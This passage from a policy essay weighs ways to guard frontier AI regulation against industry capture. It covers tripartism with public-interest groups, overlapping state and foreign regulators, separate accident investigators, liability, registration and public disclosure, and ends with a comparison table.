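In *Tripartism* (1991), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed adding a third party, a public-interest group, to the relationship between a regulator and a company. The group would receive all the information the regulator had and sit in on the regulator's negotiations with the company. It could also sue or prosecute the company under the same law the regulator uses. In workplace safety, a trade union could be the third party.

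Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators and companies to keep cooperating, because trusting a company that obeys the rules saves both sides money. But a regulator may go on trusting a company that has begun to cheat. A group with the same evidence as the regulator could bring the case that the regulator would not, so a company would gain much less from winning the regulator over.

Suppose an AI authority lets a developer sell a model only to vetted customers until the model's safeguards improve. Three months later, officials agree to lift the condition. Under tripartism, a consumer group would have seen the same test results as the officials and heard the developer's arguments. If the safeguards had not improved, the group could take the matter to court.

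A company might then try to capture the group. Ayres and Braithwaite answered that the group's position should be contestable, meaning that rival groups could compete to replace it if it grew too close to the industry, much as workers can vote out a union representative. They also wanted the group's members, not only its leaders, to have access to the information, so that a company would have to win over many people.

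Frontier AI weakens both protections. An authority could not give thousands of members details of how a model helps to make a pathogen. It would have to grant security clearance to a few of the group's staff, whom a developer could more easily befriend or hire. Rivals without clearance would struggle to show that those staff had been too lenient. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure that would help: unclassified ratings, confidential findings for the labs, and classified details of dangerous abilities. Members could at least check whether their representatives' actions were consistent with the unclassified ratings.

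A group that opposed all frontier AI could also do harm by using lawsuits to delay every model, and an incumbent might quietly fund its cases against a newcomer. In American courts, a plaintiff generally has to show a concrete injury, so Congress could not simply give a group the right to sue over a catastrophe that had not happened. The group's right to information and a seat in negotiations would be easier to establish.

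### States, investigators and foreign regulators

Congress could also leave several governments with power over the same developers by setting minimum federal requirements and letting states go further, as the SAFE AI Act would. A developer that persuaded federal officials to ignore a danger would still have to deal with state attorneys general. Companies have a strong reason to lobby for a single national rule instead, because it would leave them only one regulator to influence, though it might also spare them needless duplication.

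One drawback of duplication is that two states with the same computing threshold could still cover different models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Suppose a model's final training run took 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations, and failed attempts took another 0.2 × 10²⁶. A state that counted the failed attempts would find the model above a threshold of 10²⁶, while one that ignored them would not. Companies could design their training to stay just under the threshold. Overlapping laws also add to the fixed cost of compliance, so they may raise barriers to entry even if they protect against corrosive capture.

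Separating promotion from regulation would reduce a different conflict, because an agency that promotes an industry has a reason to overlook its dangers, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. Thomas notes that the Commerce Department traditionally promotes business, yet both the supervisor he proposes and the office the FRONTIER Act would create would be part of it. A separate agency would avoid this conflict, though he thinks it could take years to establish.

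Accident investigation can also be kept separate from regulation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air crashes but does not regulate airlines or manufacturers. It can criticise the FAA as well as Boeing. Its recommendations are not binding, so a company gains less by influencing it. An equivalent board for AI could examine serious incidents and near misses, along with any approvals that preceded them. The aviation board lets manufacturers take part in its investigations because it needs their technical knowledge, and an AI board would depend on developers even more.

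Foreign regulators are harder for an American company to influence through Washington. Other countries grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did, and the European Commission could restrict a model that American officials had approved. But foreign officials may want to protect their own companies, and many governments would rather rely on someone else's tests. Kahn points out that regulators in many countries rely heavily on the Food and Drug Administration's decisions about drugs. Google has proposed that each country test its own companies' models and recognise the others' approvals, which Thomas considers the durable solution. This would spare developers repeated tests, but it would also give a developer that captured its home regulator access to every participating market.

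### Liability, registration and disclosure

Some critics would avoid creating a powerful authority at all, because if nobody can refuse a licence, a company has no licensing decision to influence. But the alternatives all make it harder to prevent harm before a model is released.

Liability makes companies pay for harm they cause, which gives them a reason to prevent it. Judges and juries in many courts decide the cases, so a developer can't sway them all with job offers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million.

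However, this incentive is too weak for a catastrophe. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of harm, and the developer could pay at most $100 billion. The expected harm is $20 billion, but the developer's expected bill is only $1 billion. Ball also objects that most American injury cases end in settlement or dismissal, so they seldom set precedents, and that only about half the money awarded reaches victims. He argues that AI resembles electricity or the telephone network, whose providers are largely protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse. The comparison is weaker for a model that supplies dangerous instructions itself. Companies can still lobby legislators for exemptions from liability, and the kind of protection Ball proposes could become one if its conditions were weak.

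The registration scheme that Hadfield supports would require a developer to report each frontier model's size, training data, safety tests and known risks to the government before deploying the model, with penalties for fraud or serious omissions. The government would keep the information confidential. Developers would not have to meet any standard, so officials would have little discretion for a company to exploit.

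Officials could still stop a model quickly by suspending its registration if they discovered a serious danger. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a recruit may legally work, and stop using it if its registration was suspended. This might prevent harm if one developer's report revealed a danger in another's model. But a developer could register a hazardous model that nobody outside had tested and begin selling it immediately. The power to suspend would also once again let officials favour one company or punish another.

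Public disclosure gives officials even less power. A company would have to mislead not only the regulator but also journalists, researchers and competitors, who could compare its claims with their own experience of the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think helping society understand the risks may be regulation's main task for now, which is a good reason to begin with disclosure. But a company may honestly disclose a danger and still release the model.

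The table compares how far each design would limit the routes to capture, and whether it could stop a dangerous model before release.

| Design | Routes it helps to block | Routes it leaves open | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised self-regulatory organisation | Loss of staff to better-paid jobs; presidential dismissal of the board | Industry funding; industry-drafted standards; shared outlook | Yes, if approval is compulsory |
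| Regulatory markets | Developers writing their own tests; dependence on one regulator | Developers' choice of regulator; hopes of future contracts; shared staff | Yes, if the government requires a passing test |
| Ball's private governance | Some of the reward for choosing a lenient regulator | Developers' choice of regulator; shared staff; the option not to join | No |
| Tripartism | Private bargains with officials; some control of evidence | The group's funding, hopes of future jobs and shared outlook | Through the authority or a court |
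| State laws above a federal minimum | Influence over federal officials alone | Lobbying for a single weak rule; reliance on the same company evidence | Depends on state law |
| Separate safety investigators | A duty to promote the industry; concealment of regulators' mistakes | Dependence on developers' logs and engineers | No |
| Foreign regulators | Influence over one country's officials | Automatic recognition of other countries' approvals; protection of local companies | In their own markets |
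| Liability | The revolving door; influence over a single agency | Lobbying for exemptions; control of evidence | Rarely |
| Registration | Influence over standards and test results | Incomplete reports; political use of suspension | Only by suspending registration |
| Public disclosure | Secret agreements about what companies reveal | Control of evidence; vague or selective reporting | No |
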